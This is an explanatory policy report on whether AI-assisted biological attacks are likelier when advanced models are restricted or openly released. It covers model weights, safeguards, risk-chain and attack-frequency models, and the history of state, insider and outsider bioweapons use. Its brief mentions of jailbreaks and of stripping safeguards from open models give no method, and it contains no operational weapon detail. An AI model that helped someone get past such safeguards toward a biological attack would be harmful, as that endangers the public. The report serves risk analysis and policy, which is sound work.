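# Are AI-enabled biological attacks more likely if advanced models are restricted to elites or if their weights are released openly?

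## What exactly is being compared?

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or crops. Such attacks have been rare, partly because they require knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain biology, help plan experiments and suggest why they failed. Governments and AI developers have therefore asked whether these systems could enable more people to carry out an attack. A 2023 White House executive order called for tests of that possibility, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

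One policy would restrict the most capable models to governments, the companies that build the models and vetted institutions. The other would publish the model weights for anyone to download. The likelihood of an AI-assisted biological attack under each policy depends on who would have access, who among them would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and what would stop them.

### Model weights

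A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Developers adjust the weights during training, which takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights fit in ordinary computer files. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the programmer Willison (2026), they comprise 2.8 trillion parameters and take up 1.56 terabytes, which is small enough for an external hard drive.

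Anyone who has a model's files, and computers powerful enough to run them, can use the model without an account, retrain it on their own data, leave no record of their questions with anyone else, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. If the developer keeps the files, users have to send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can log each question, block it, pass it to a weaker model or close the user's account.

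In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). No government could cut off access to Kimi K3 in this way. It could order websites to take the files down, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

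A developer who holds the weights can also change the safeguards after launch. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, and in its own tests the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). It could tighten them again just as easily. A company that publishes its weights has to do its safety work beforehand. For example, Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). After publication the developer has only the licence to rely on, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes licences as weak protection. Its example is Meta, whose open models were allegedly used in Chinese military work that the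 licence prohibited.

### Three access arrangements

Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives a current example, reporting that the model's weights have been on Hugging Face, the main online repository for such files, since early November. Developers of such models commonly keep the training data and some of the code to themselves, so outsiders can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The label "open source", which people often use for these models, therefore overstates how open they are. The missing data and code matter little for misuse, since the weights are what let someone use and repurpose the model.

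Most users are unlikely to run an open model as large as K3 themselves, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, but they can rent access to it. Willison counted seven companies already selling access to K3 through a single online marketplace. Each host can monitor its own customers and turn them away, much as Anthropic can, but it has no control over other hosts or over anyone with the money and equipment to run a private copy.

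Under closed public access, the developer keeps the weights, sells use of the model to the general public, and uses safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans to try to prevent harmful use. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, works this way. Anyone can subscribe. When a filter flags a biology question, an older and less capable model usually answers it, and by default Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that without such limits, people could misuse the model to "build dangerous bioweapons". The safeguards are imperfect, and Anthropic wrote in its June statement that it suspects no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques users employ to get around safeguards.

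Restricted access means that the developer keeps the weights private and only states, vetted institutions and the developer itself may use the model. The nearest current example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open to organisations that pass a verification process for security teams or life scientists. This kind of scheme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, is called a trusted access programme. Mythos 5.2 fits the definition only partly, because Anthropic restricts certain abilities while selling the rest to everyone as Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

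The first Mythos model, earlier in 2026, came closer to true restriction. Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it put a model of the same class on public sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Restriction can therefore be brief. The developer also does not always decide alone who counts as trustworthy. After the June order, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the government had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

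| | Open release | Closed public access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone with the hardware, or a customer of any host | The general public, within safeguards | States, the developer, vetted institutions |
| Who can modify it | Anyone with a copy | The developer | The developer |
| Who can watch its use | Each host, for its own customers; nobody else for a private copy | The developer | The developer |
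| Who can switch it off | Nobody, once copies have spread | The developer, or a government with power over it | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Current example | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

### What a policy adds or removes

All three arrangements coexist. A biologist can download K3.1 Pro, subscribe to Fable 5.2 and, if their employer is eligible, apply for Mythos 5.2. Chinese open-weight language models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), although one person may account for many downloads. The strongest models are closed, but open ones trail them by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

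Besides language models, biologists use specialised AI tools that predict or design proteins and genetic sequences. A rule that covered only chatbots would not restrict these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them across 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, and it found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it.

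So a government or company deciding whether to release a new model controls only what that model adds to the models people can already get, rather than choosing between a world of open models and a world of restricted ones. The extra risk a release creates is its marginal risk. Anthropic made an argument of this kind against the June order. As the company understood it, the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed some software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround.

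The argument is sound for a single release, but using each model's predecessor as the baseline can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases raised the chance of an attack by 5 per cent over the one before, the chance after the tenth would be about 63 per cent higher than before the first.

Marginal risk differs from uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Marginal risk also depends on what else is available. A model could give large uplift and still add almost no risk if people could already download a near-identical one for free. In one early test of uplift, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 100 participants work on written questions about creating biological threats. Access to its GPT-4 model improved their accuracy at most mildly over internet access alone, and the difference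 was not statistically significant.

Such a test compares a model with the internet. Other published work compares open weights with closed models sold to the public. Neither comparison measures what would happen if only a few institutions had access to a model, and there is much less evidence about that arrangement.

Access is hard to police under any arrangement because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Weapons work and ordinary research often need the same materials and technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity, and the same class of models helped speed up vaccine development. A filter that checks only the question may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm. It may also stop people who are neither. Before the August update, Fable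 5's filters were catching questions about symptoms and lab results. Trusted access programmes try to solve this by checking the person as well as the question, but they depend on how good that check is.

### Three outcomes

People who disagree about access are sometimes arguing about the likelihood of different events. The broadest is any biological attack, including one that makes a few people ill, and a much narrower one is an attack with mass casualties. Use by a state is a separate matter, since a state may act in secret, on a small scale or in war, and has resources that no private group can match.

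Developers' safety thresholds mostly concern mass casualties. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's risk assessment, describes the company's threshold as whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic thought the first Mythos model had probably crossed this threshold, though it still rated the catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible with its protections in place. A model well below the threshold could still help with a small attack, and a threshold based on people with basic training is of little use for judging how much a model could help a state.

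Which policy looks more dangerous can depend on whether we compare attack frequency, meaning the number of successful attacks per year, or expected deaths, which weights that number by how many people each attack kills. As an invented example, open release might lead to one extra attack a year that kills five people, while restricted access might lead to a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a state attack that kills a million. Attack frequency would then be a thousand times higher under open release, but expected deaths would be 200 times higher under restriction, at 1,000 a year against five. If open release also gave some private group even a small chance of starting a pandemic, it could have the higher expected deaths as well. Much of the disagreement over access is about numbers like these, which nobody knows well.

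### Who might attack, and how

The comparison involves three classes of actor. Outsiders are people or groups with no state backing and no position in a biological laboratory. Insiders have legitimate access to a laboratory, a pathogen or a restricted model, and misuse it. States act through their armed forces, intelligence services or weapons institutes. A government scientist following orders counts as part of the state, but becomes an insider by stealing material for a private purpose.

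A model helps different kinds of attackers in different ways. Chan and colleagues argue that lone outsiders gain mostly information and troubleshooting and remain limited by their own skill and by the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into real capacity. Insiders can get past verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into the model less effective against them. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

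Any of these actors would broadly have to form the intent to attack, plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. AI has so far helped mainly with work that people can do at a computer, so its clearest contribution is to planning, with some help when production goes wrong. Other defences act at other stages. For example, synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and what they order, works at the acquisition stage whether or not a model's weights are public.

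Restricting access keeps most outsiders from using the newest models and leaves fewer people to monitor, but fewer users does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Those who keep access are states and the staff of vetted institutions, and states have run the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Open release gives the same models to a far larger population. Almost all of these people have no wish to hurt anyone and most lack the skill to do it, but a few might have both the intent and the skill.

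## How can the chance of an attack be broken down by who has access?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off between a few capable actors and many weaker ones. They used it to study whether amateur biologists, disgruntled researchers or governments were the most likely source of a biological event. Their work covered biotechnology in general and was done before chatbots could help with laboratory work.

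### The risk chain

In the model, an attack is a chain of steps that an actor must complete. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) uses a version with six steps: the actor forms the intent, makes a plan, obtains biological data, creates the pathogen, tests it and disperses it.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that the steps are independent, so the chance of completing the chain is the chances at each step multiplied together. An actor's chance at each step rises with its power (roughly, its skill and resources) along an S-shaped curve, from almost nil for the weakest actors to almost certain for the strongest. They also assume that power follows a power law, which means that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. With N steps of equal difficulty, the share of events that come from actors at a given level of power is then proportional to:

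number of actors at that level × (their chance of passing one step)^N

Because of the exponent, a moderate advantage at each step becomes a very large one by the end. If, to use invented figures, a weak actor has a 30 per cent chance at each step and a strong one has 90 per cent, then over six steps the weak actor succeeds about 0.07 per cent of the time and the strong one about 53 per cent, a ratio of 729 to one. Even if 300 weak actors try for every strong one, an attack is more than twice as likely to come from the strong actor as from all the weak ones combined. With only three steps, the ratio falls to 27 to one, and an attack is about 11 times as likely to come from the weak actors.

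Sandberg and Nelson found that this pattern holds in general. In their model, if an event occurs, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most.

The result about the hardest step matters for AI because a model may help a great deal with steps that were never the obstacle. If an actor has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of five steps and a 1 per cent chance at the sixth, perfect help with the five easy steps raises the overall chance from 0.6 per cent to 1 per cent. Help that raises the chance at the sixth step to 10 per cent raises the overall chance tenfold, to about 6 per cent. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* roughly rates the six steps of an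 attack, with intent, planning and data as the easy ones. It rates creating and testing the pathogen as demanding in time, money, knowledge and resources, and dispersal as quick but expensive and demanding in knowledge. It concludes that AI's effect on the last three steps probably deserves more study than its effect on the first three.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step by far is testing how an engineered agent spreads. He says an agent must spread by itself and be new to defenders to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can predict from an organism's genes how it will spread through a real population, so an attacker would have to test it, which Montague estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only a highly resourced actor could do this, and that AI would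 not change this because the missing data lie outside the laboratory. He presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he thinks claim that weak actors pose most of the danger. Their abstract supports that reading only for short chains of steps, and the two papers largely agree about long ones. Montague's multiplier is a judgement that nobody has tested by measurement, and his argument leaves out attacks with known pathogens, which he expects existing vaccines and experience to contain.

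The risk chain gives the likely source of an attack that has already happened. It does not give the number of attacks to expect, and it starts from actors who already intend harm. Comparing access policies also requires a term for the number of attempts, because a government with excellent laboratories but no wish to attack makes none.

### A formula for attack frequency

The expected number of successful attacks per year is a sum over outsiders, insiders and states:

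attack frequency = sum over classes of (attempts per year × chance of success × chance of not being stopped)

The chance of success is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody intervened, given the model the class can use under the access arrangement. The chance of not being stopped covers every intervention, from a refused DNA order to an arrest. Multiplying each class's result by the average number of deaths per successful attack and adding the products gives expected deaths.

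For example, if outsiders made ten serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection, they would succeed 0.01 times a year, or once a century. Suppose open release raised the attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 1 per cent. The rate would triple to 0.03 a year, even though attempts rose by only half and the chance of success only doubled.

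The calculation has to be done separately for each class because a single uplift figure would hide who gains. Chan and colleagues ask for evaluations to report uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise. The effect of safeguards also differs by class. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's. It says that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to do so, and that the main concern is highly motivated users. That evidence compares open release with closed public access. Under restricted access, outsiders would have no account to misuse, so for them the gap between open release and restricted access should be at least as wide.

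The closest published calculation is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic takes off, and the deaths if it does. He does this separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others.

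He then supposes that a future AI system enables an additional 10 per cent of the science graduates to make a virus, and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges are very wide, with the 90 per cent interval for the higher probability running from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

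In Righetti's figures, weaker actors also overtake stronger ones, as Sandberg and Nelson predicted. If we multiply his central figures for the number of people, their ability and their willingness, ignoring the chance of being caught, biologists with doctorates account for about half of the capable attempts before the AI system arrives and about a tenth afterwards. Their ability doubles, but the number of other people who could succeed grows about tenfold.

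For outsiders, Righetti's two scenarios reasonably approximate restricted access that never leaks and open release of a model well beyond what people can already download, although he does not compare access arrangements himself. Neither scenario fits closed public access well, because safeguards would block some of the help, and neither covers states.

The number of attempts is the hardest term to estimate, because nobody knows how many people would try if trying were easier. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and predicts that many people and groups will be motivated once the technology is widely available. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI's help with planning also makes bombings and other attacks easier, so someone who wants to kill may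 still choose a simpler weapon. Righetti takes a middle position, assuming that the share of people without biology doctorates who would try in a given year doubles. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* concludes that the data for such calculations do not exist, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

### Why restriction starts with an advantage

Open release gives a model to everyone, including the states and insiders who could use it under restricted access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that an open model, unlike a proprietary one, reaches every type of actor at once, and the developer cannot choose to exclude some of them. It suggests that developers may therefore need to set lower capability limits for open models.

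The inclusion argument is that restriction cannot produce more attacks than open release if elites behave the same way and defences work equally well under both policies. Under restriction, some potential attackers can't get the model, and none get anything they wouldn't also have under open release.

The argument holds even if weights leak. If a hostile state steals a restricted model's weights, restriction loses part of its benefit, but that state could have downloaded the weights under open release. Theft alone can therefore raise the risk under restriction at most to the level of open release.

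Restriction can therefore raise the total only by changing what elites do or by weakening defence and detection. It might do so in several ways:

- A state with sole access might find biological weapons more attractive, because its rivals could not match them or prepare against them.
- States left out might assume that the others are using their models for weapons and start programmes of their own. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, warn that the logic of deterrence could push states in this direction in unstable times.
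- Developers might build more dangerous models, or hand over less guarded versions of them, if they never expected to publish the weights.
- Insiders at vetted institutions might attract less suspicion because they had passed a check, and fewer outsiders would understand what the model let them do.
- Hospitals, small laboratories and screening companies outside the vetted group would have to defend against attacks without the best model.
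- Fewer independent researchers could study the model and discover how people might misuse it.

A developer that monitors use of a closed model may notice an attempted attack that would go unseen on a private computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this monitoring as an advantage of closed models, and the wider community's search for threats as an advantage of open ones. It is unclear which would stop more attacks.

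*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the effect on defence in more detail. The model covers dual-use AI in general, with illustrations from cybersecurity. It compares open weights with "controlled hosted or gated access", which includes both closed public access and restricted access. Under such control, well-resourced adversaries and ordinary defenders each wait until they can steal an adequate substitute, develop one themselves or get one from a competitor's release. At the paper's baseline rates, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

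If a group finds substitutes for a restricted model at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release would raise its expected capability at that time by e^(−λt) times the model's full usefulness. With Commey's rates, the gain after one year is 39 per cent of full usefulness for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders. Release therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability, provided the model is equally useful to both.

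This is compatible with the inclusion argument, because adversaries still get the model later under restriction than under open release, which gives it to them on the first day. In Commey's model, restriction does harm only when the loss to defenders outweighs the delay and the prevented misuse. He does not conclude that release is generally safer, and each of the four policies he tests comes out best under some assumptions.

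Commey's third group is opportunistic attackers, who resemble outsiders. He suggests that they usually have very little access to substitutes, so release would give them nearly the full benefit of the model. That is doubtful while other companies keep publishing weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in the company's August 2025 tests. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. With such substitutes available, releasing another model adds little risk from outsiders, so restricting it has little benefit.

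Defending against disease is also slower than defending software. A programmer can fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, but a vaccine needs trials and factories however good the model is. Restricting models would weaken defence against disease less if the vetted group included the main vaccine developers and public-health laboratories.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented to show how the parts of the formula interact. The multiplier k is the factor by which sole access increases attacks by states. If k is 1, states attack equally often under both policies.

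| | Successful attacks per year, restricted access | Successful attacks per year, open release | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| Insiders | 0.01 | 0.015 | 10,000 |
| States | 0.002k | 0.002 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 0.02 + 0.002k | 0.047 | |

Restriction leads to more attacks only if 0.02 + 0.002k is greater than 0.047, which requires k to exceed 13.5. That means states would have to go from one attack every 500 years to more than one every 37 years.

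The threshold is far lower for expected deaths. Open release leads to 2,180 expected deaths a year, of which 2,000 come from states. Restriction leads to 110 plus 2,000k, so it is worse once k exceeds about 1.035. That increase amounts to one additional state attack in roughly 14,000 years, which no historical record could confirm or rule out.

If every attack can kill a million people, the number of deaths per attack cancels out and the threshold returns to 13.5. In general, with these attack rates, restriction is worse for expected deaths when k exceeds:

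1 + 10 × (deaths per outsider attack ÷ deaths per state attack) + 2.5 × (deaths per insider attack ÷ deaths per state attack)

Much of the disagreement about expected deaths therefore depends on how destructive a private attack could be. If Montague is right that only highly resourced actors can cause a global catastrophe, both ratios are small, and even a slight change in state behaviour could make restriction the more dangerous policy. If Righetti is right that a lone attacker could start an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, the ratios are large, and restriction would remain safer even if state behaviour changed considerably. The averages are also sensitive to rare disasters. If one outsider attack in ten killed a million people and the rest killed 1,000, the threshold would rise from 1.035 to about 2.

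Replacing the invented outsider and insider rows with Righetti's estimate gives a rough idea of the scale. His AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers. If states account for 2,000 expected deaths a year, k would have to exceed 7 before restriction did more harm. With his reviewers' medians, the increase is 6,000 deaths a year (from 2,000 to 8,000), and k would have to exceed 4. Both thresholds depend on the invented rate of one state attack in 500 years. If the rate were one in 5,000 years, the first threshold would be 61.

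If restriction weakened defences, it could be worse than open release even if states behaved identically under both policies. With the table's figures and k = 1, restriction would be worse for expected deaths if it made attacks by every class about 3.3 per cent more likely to succeed. It would be worse for attack frequency only if it made them more than twice as likely to succeed.

Attack frequency therefore depends mainly on how many outsiders and insiders would try and how much the model would help them. Expected deaths can depend almost entirely on states, about which there is much less research. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain paper. They write that the focus on individual attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist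 groups "dangerously under-examined".

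## Who has made and used biological weapons so far?

States have killed tens of thousands of people with biological weapons, nearly all of them in one war, while insiders and outsiders have killed very few. Almost all of this happened before AI could help an attacker much, so the record cannot show whether open release, closed public access or restricted access is safest. It is still a starting point for estimating how often each class attempts an attack and how often those attempts succeed.

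### States

*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) estimates that only about two dozen countries have organised a biological weapons programme since 1900. The number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

Japan ran the only programme that led to large-scale use. The army's Unit 731, under the physician Ishii Shiro, worked near Harbin in occupied north-east China from the mid-1930s until 1945. It had roughly 3,000 staff, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments and spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, estimates that biological warfare killed several tens of thousands of people in the 20th century, mainly in Japanese attacks on China. Some historians estimate several hundred thousand.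 The toll is hard to establish because the army destroyed much of the evidence in 1945 and natural epidemics were also common in wartime China.

The Soviet Union built the largest programme, which lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that the government created in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Cross and Carus note that little is known about how the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons, and that its military may never have had a doctrine for using them on the battlefield.

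The best-documented deaths from the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The Jewish Virtual Library repeats a 1991 estimate of 400 to 1,200 deaths. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* gives 66, the number that American and Russian scientists documented after the Soviet Union collapsed. The lower figure has much better evidence, but it is a minimum because the KGB had confiscated hospital records. The accident does not count towards attack frequency, but it shows that a state programme can kill people without anyone deciding to use the weapons.

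South Africa's Project Coast was smaller and was aimed instead at the apartheid government's opponents. From 1981 until the mid-1990s, the military doctor Wouter Basson led its work on poisons and pathogens, partly through front companies. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002. There is no agreed count of the project's victims. According to Cross and Carus, most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. They add that such use has usually gone undetected, as when Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas.

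In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of killing the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin found in the skin of Ecuadorian dart frogs, according to *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD calls the toxin a chemical weapon, but using it would also count as a biological attack under a definition that includes toxins. A few killings like this each decade would make states the most frequent attackers but add almost nothing to expected deaths.

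### State programmes today

In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably can produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. It says most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for tactical uses such as targeted killings, but some have recently pursued, kept or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities. It expects Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly.

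The U.S. State Department (2025) is more specific in its compliance report, which covers 2024:

- Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes and are violating the convention.
- Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, though it is unknown whether its leaders have ordered scientists to keep that option open.
- China has done research with possible weapons applications, and the United States cannot tell whether it ever dismantled the programme it is thought to have run from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

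The report also judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, though it does not claim that China has done so. If that judgement is right, open release helps state programmes as well as private attackers, which is a premise of the inclusion argument.

The most visible activity is in Russia. The State Department reports that renovation continues at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once studied viruses as weapons. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that Russia is building a new maximum-containment laboratory at a military virology site with a history of work on Ebola, Marburg and smallpox. A country might also want such a laboratory for defence, so construction alone does not show its purpose.

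Intelligence agencies have often misjudged biological weapons programmes. Cross and Carus write that during the Second World War the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was, and that US intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Politics can also interfere with these assessments. In 2005, US senators considering John Bolton for ambassador to the United Nations argued over whether intelligence supported his earlier claims about a biological weapons effort in Cuba (Arms Control Today, 2005). Cross and Carus think agencies still have little chance of detecting a small covert programme, because its research looks almost exactly like civilian science.

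### Insiders

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

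The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its scientific work. Their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins was responsible for, but that the science alone could not prove where they came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as the records of Ivins's late hours in the laboratory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is also cautious, saying that the anthrax appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory with capabilities far beyond anything a terrorist could achieve.

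If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. A trusted access programme would probably have approved him, because he had relevant training, a suitable employer and a legitimate reason to ask about anthrax.

The attack also led to a large expansion of biodefence research. Klotz and Sylvester report that the number of high-security laboratories working on pathogens grew to more than 1,000, and argue that the race for countermeasures may have made a bioterrorist attack more likely. More laboratories mean more potential insiders, but no similar attack has followed in the 25 years since, which suggests that each additional insider adds little danger.

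Other insiders have attacked on a smaller scale. In 1996, for example, a laboratory worker at a Dallas hospital gave colleagues contaminated pastries and made 12 of them ill. The bacteria matched the laboratory's own stock.

### Outsiders

The largest outsider attack by number of people harmed took place in The Dalles, Oregon, in 1984. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Public-health investigators at first concluded that the outbreak was not deliberate. The attack was discovered only about a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his aides.

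Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of members and plenty of money, wanted to kill on a far larger scale. In the early 1990s it tried several times to release botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no confirmed casualties. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, partly blames the failure on the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology. He may have misunderstood basic facts about one agent, and he could not make a harmless strain of the other dangerous even though he had relevant written instructions. Sandbrink suggests that he might have succeeded with troubleshooting help from an AI assistant, but acknowledges that the cult had other problems. In 1995 Aum killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

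Al-Qaeda also tried to develop anthrax, under a microbiologist who specialised in food production, but never produced a usable weapon. Both groups had a trained scientist but lacked people with practical experience of the particular work, who are much harder to recruit in secret.

### Attempts and deaths

Counts of private attacks vary with the definition. Carus (2001), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, compiled cases of both terrorism and crime from the whole 20th century. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* refers to six commonly cited bioterrorism incidents. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Her count must leave out many minor crimes, since criminals deliberately contaminated food with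 biological agents at least eight times between 1906 and 1970.

The table leaves out murders of individuals, including state assassinations, because their number is unknown.

| | Known efforts | Deaths | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | About two dozen programmes since 1900, one of which led to large-scale use | Several tens of thousands, mainly in China | Some estimates for China are much higher |
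| Insiders | One fatal attack, in 2001, and a few smaller poisonings | 5 | The FBI never had to prove its case in court |
| Outsiders | A handful of serious efforts, including the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda | None confirmed | Small attacks can pass for natural outbreaks |

States therefore account for well over 99 per cent of the deaths. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's prediction, based on their risk chain, that powerful actors are the most likely to cause an event that takes many difficult steps. But this is weak confirmation because one Japanese campaign caused most of the deaths. Without it, a list of deliberate attacks on groups would include very few deaths caused by any class of actor.

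### Why attacks are rare

In December 2008, *World at Risk*, a US commission's report, predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It also described biological weapons as easier for terrorists to obtain and use than nuclear ones. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* observes that the report arguably did not substantiate its forecast. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. Explanations for why such attacks remain rare point either to a lack of ability among most people who might want to attack or to a lack of motive among most who could.

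Biological weapons are hard to control. An attacker cannot aim a contagious disease or set the pace of its spread, and a state that vaccinated its own people first would reveal its plan, as Second Thoughts points out. The United States never included the agents it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, and Sandbrink thinks this was probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. Cross and Carus think states lost interest mainly because the weapons had little military use, and less because of any moral taboo. Military usefulness matters less to a cult that wants to kill indiscriminately, or to a secret service that wants to kill one person.

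Almost anyone with a practical goal could also use a cheaper and more predictable weapon, such as a gun or a bomb. Aum made a similar substitution when it switched to sarin, although making sarin also took considerable expertise.

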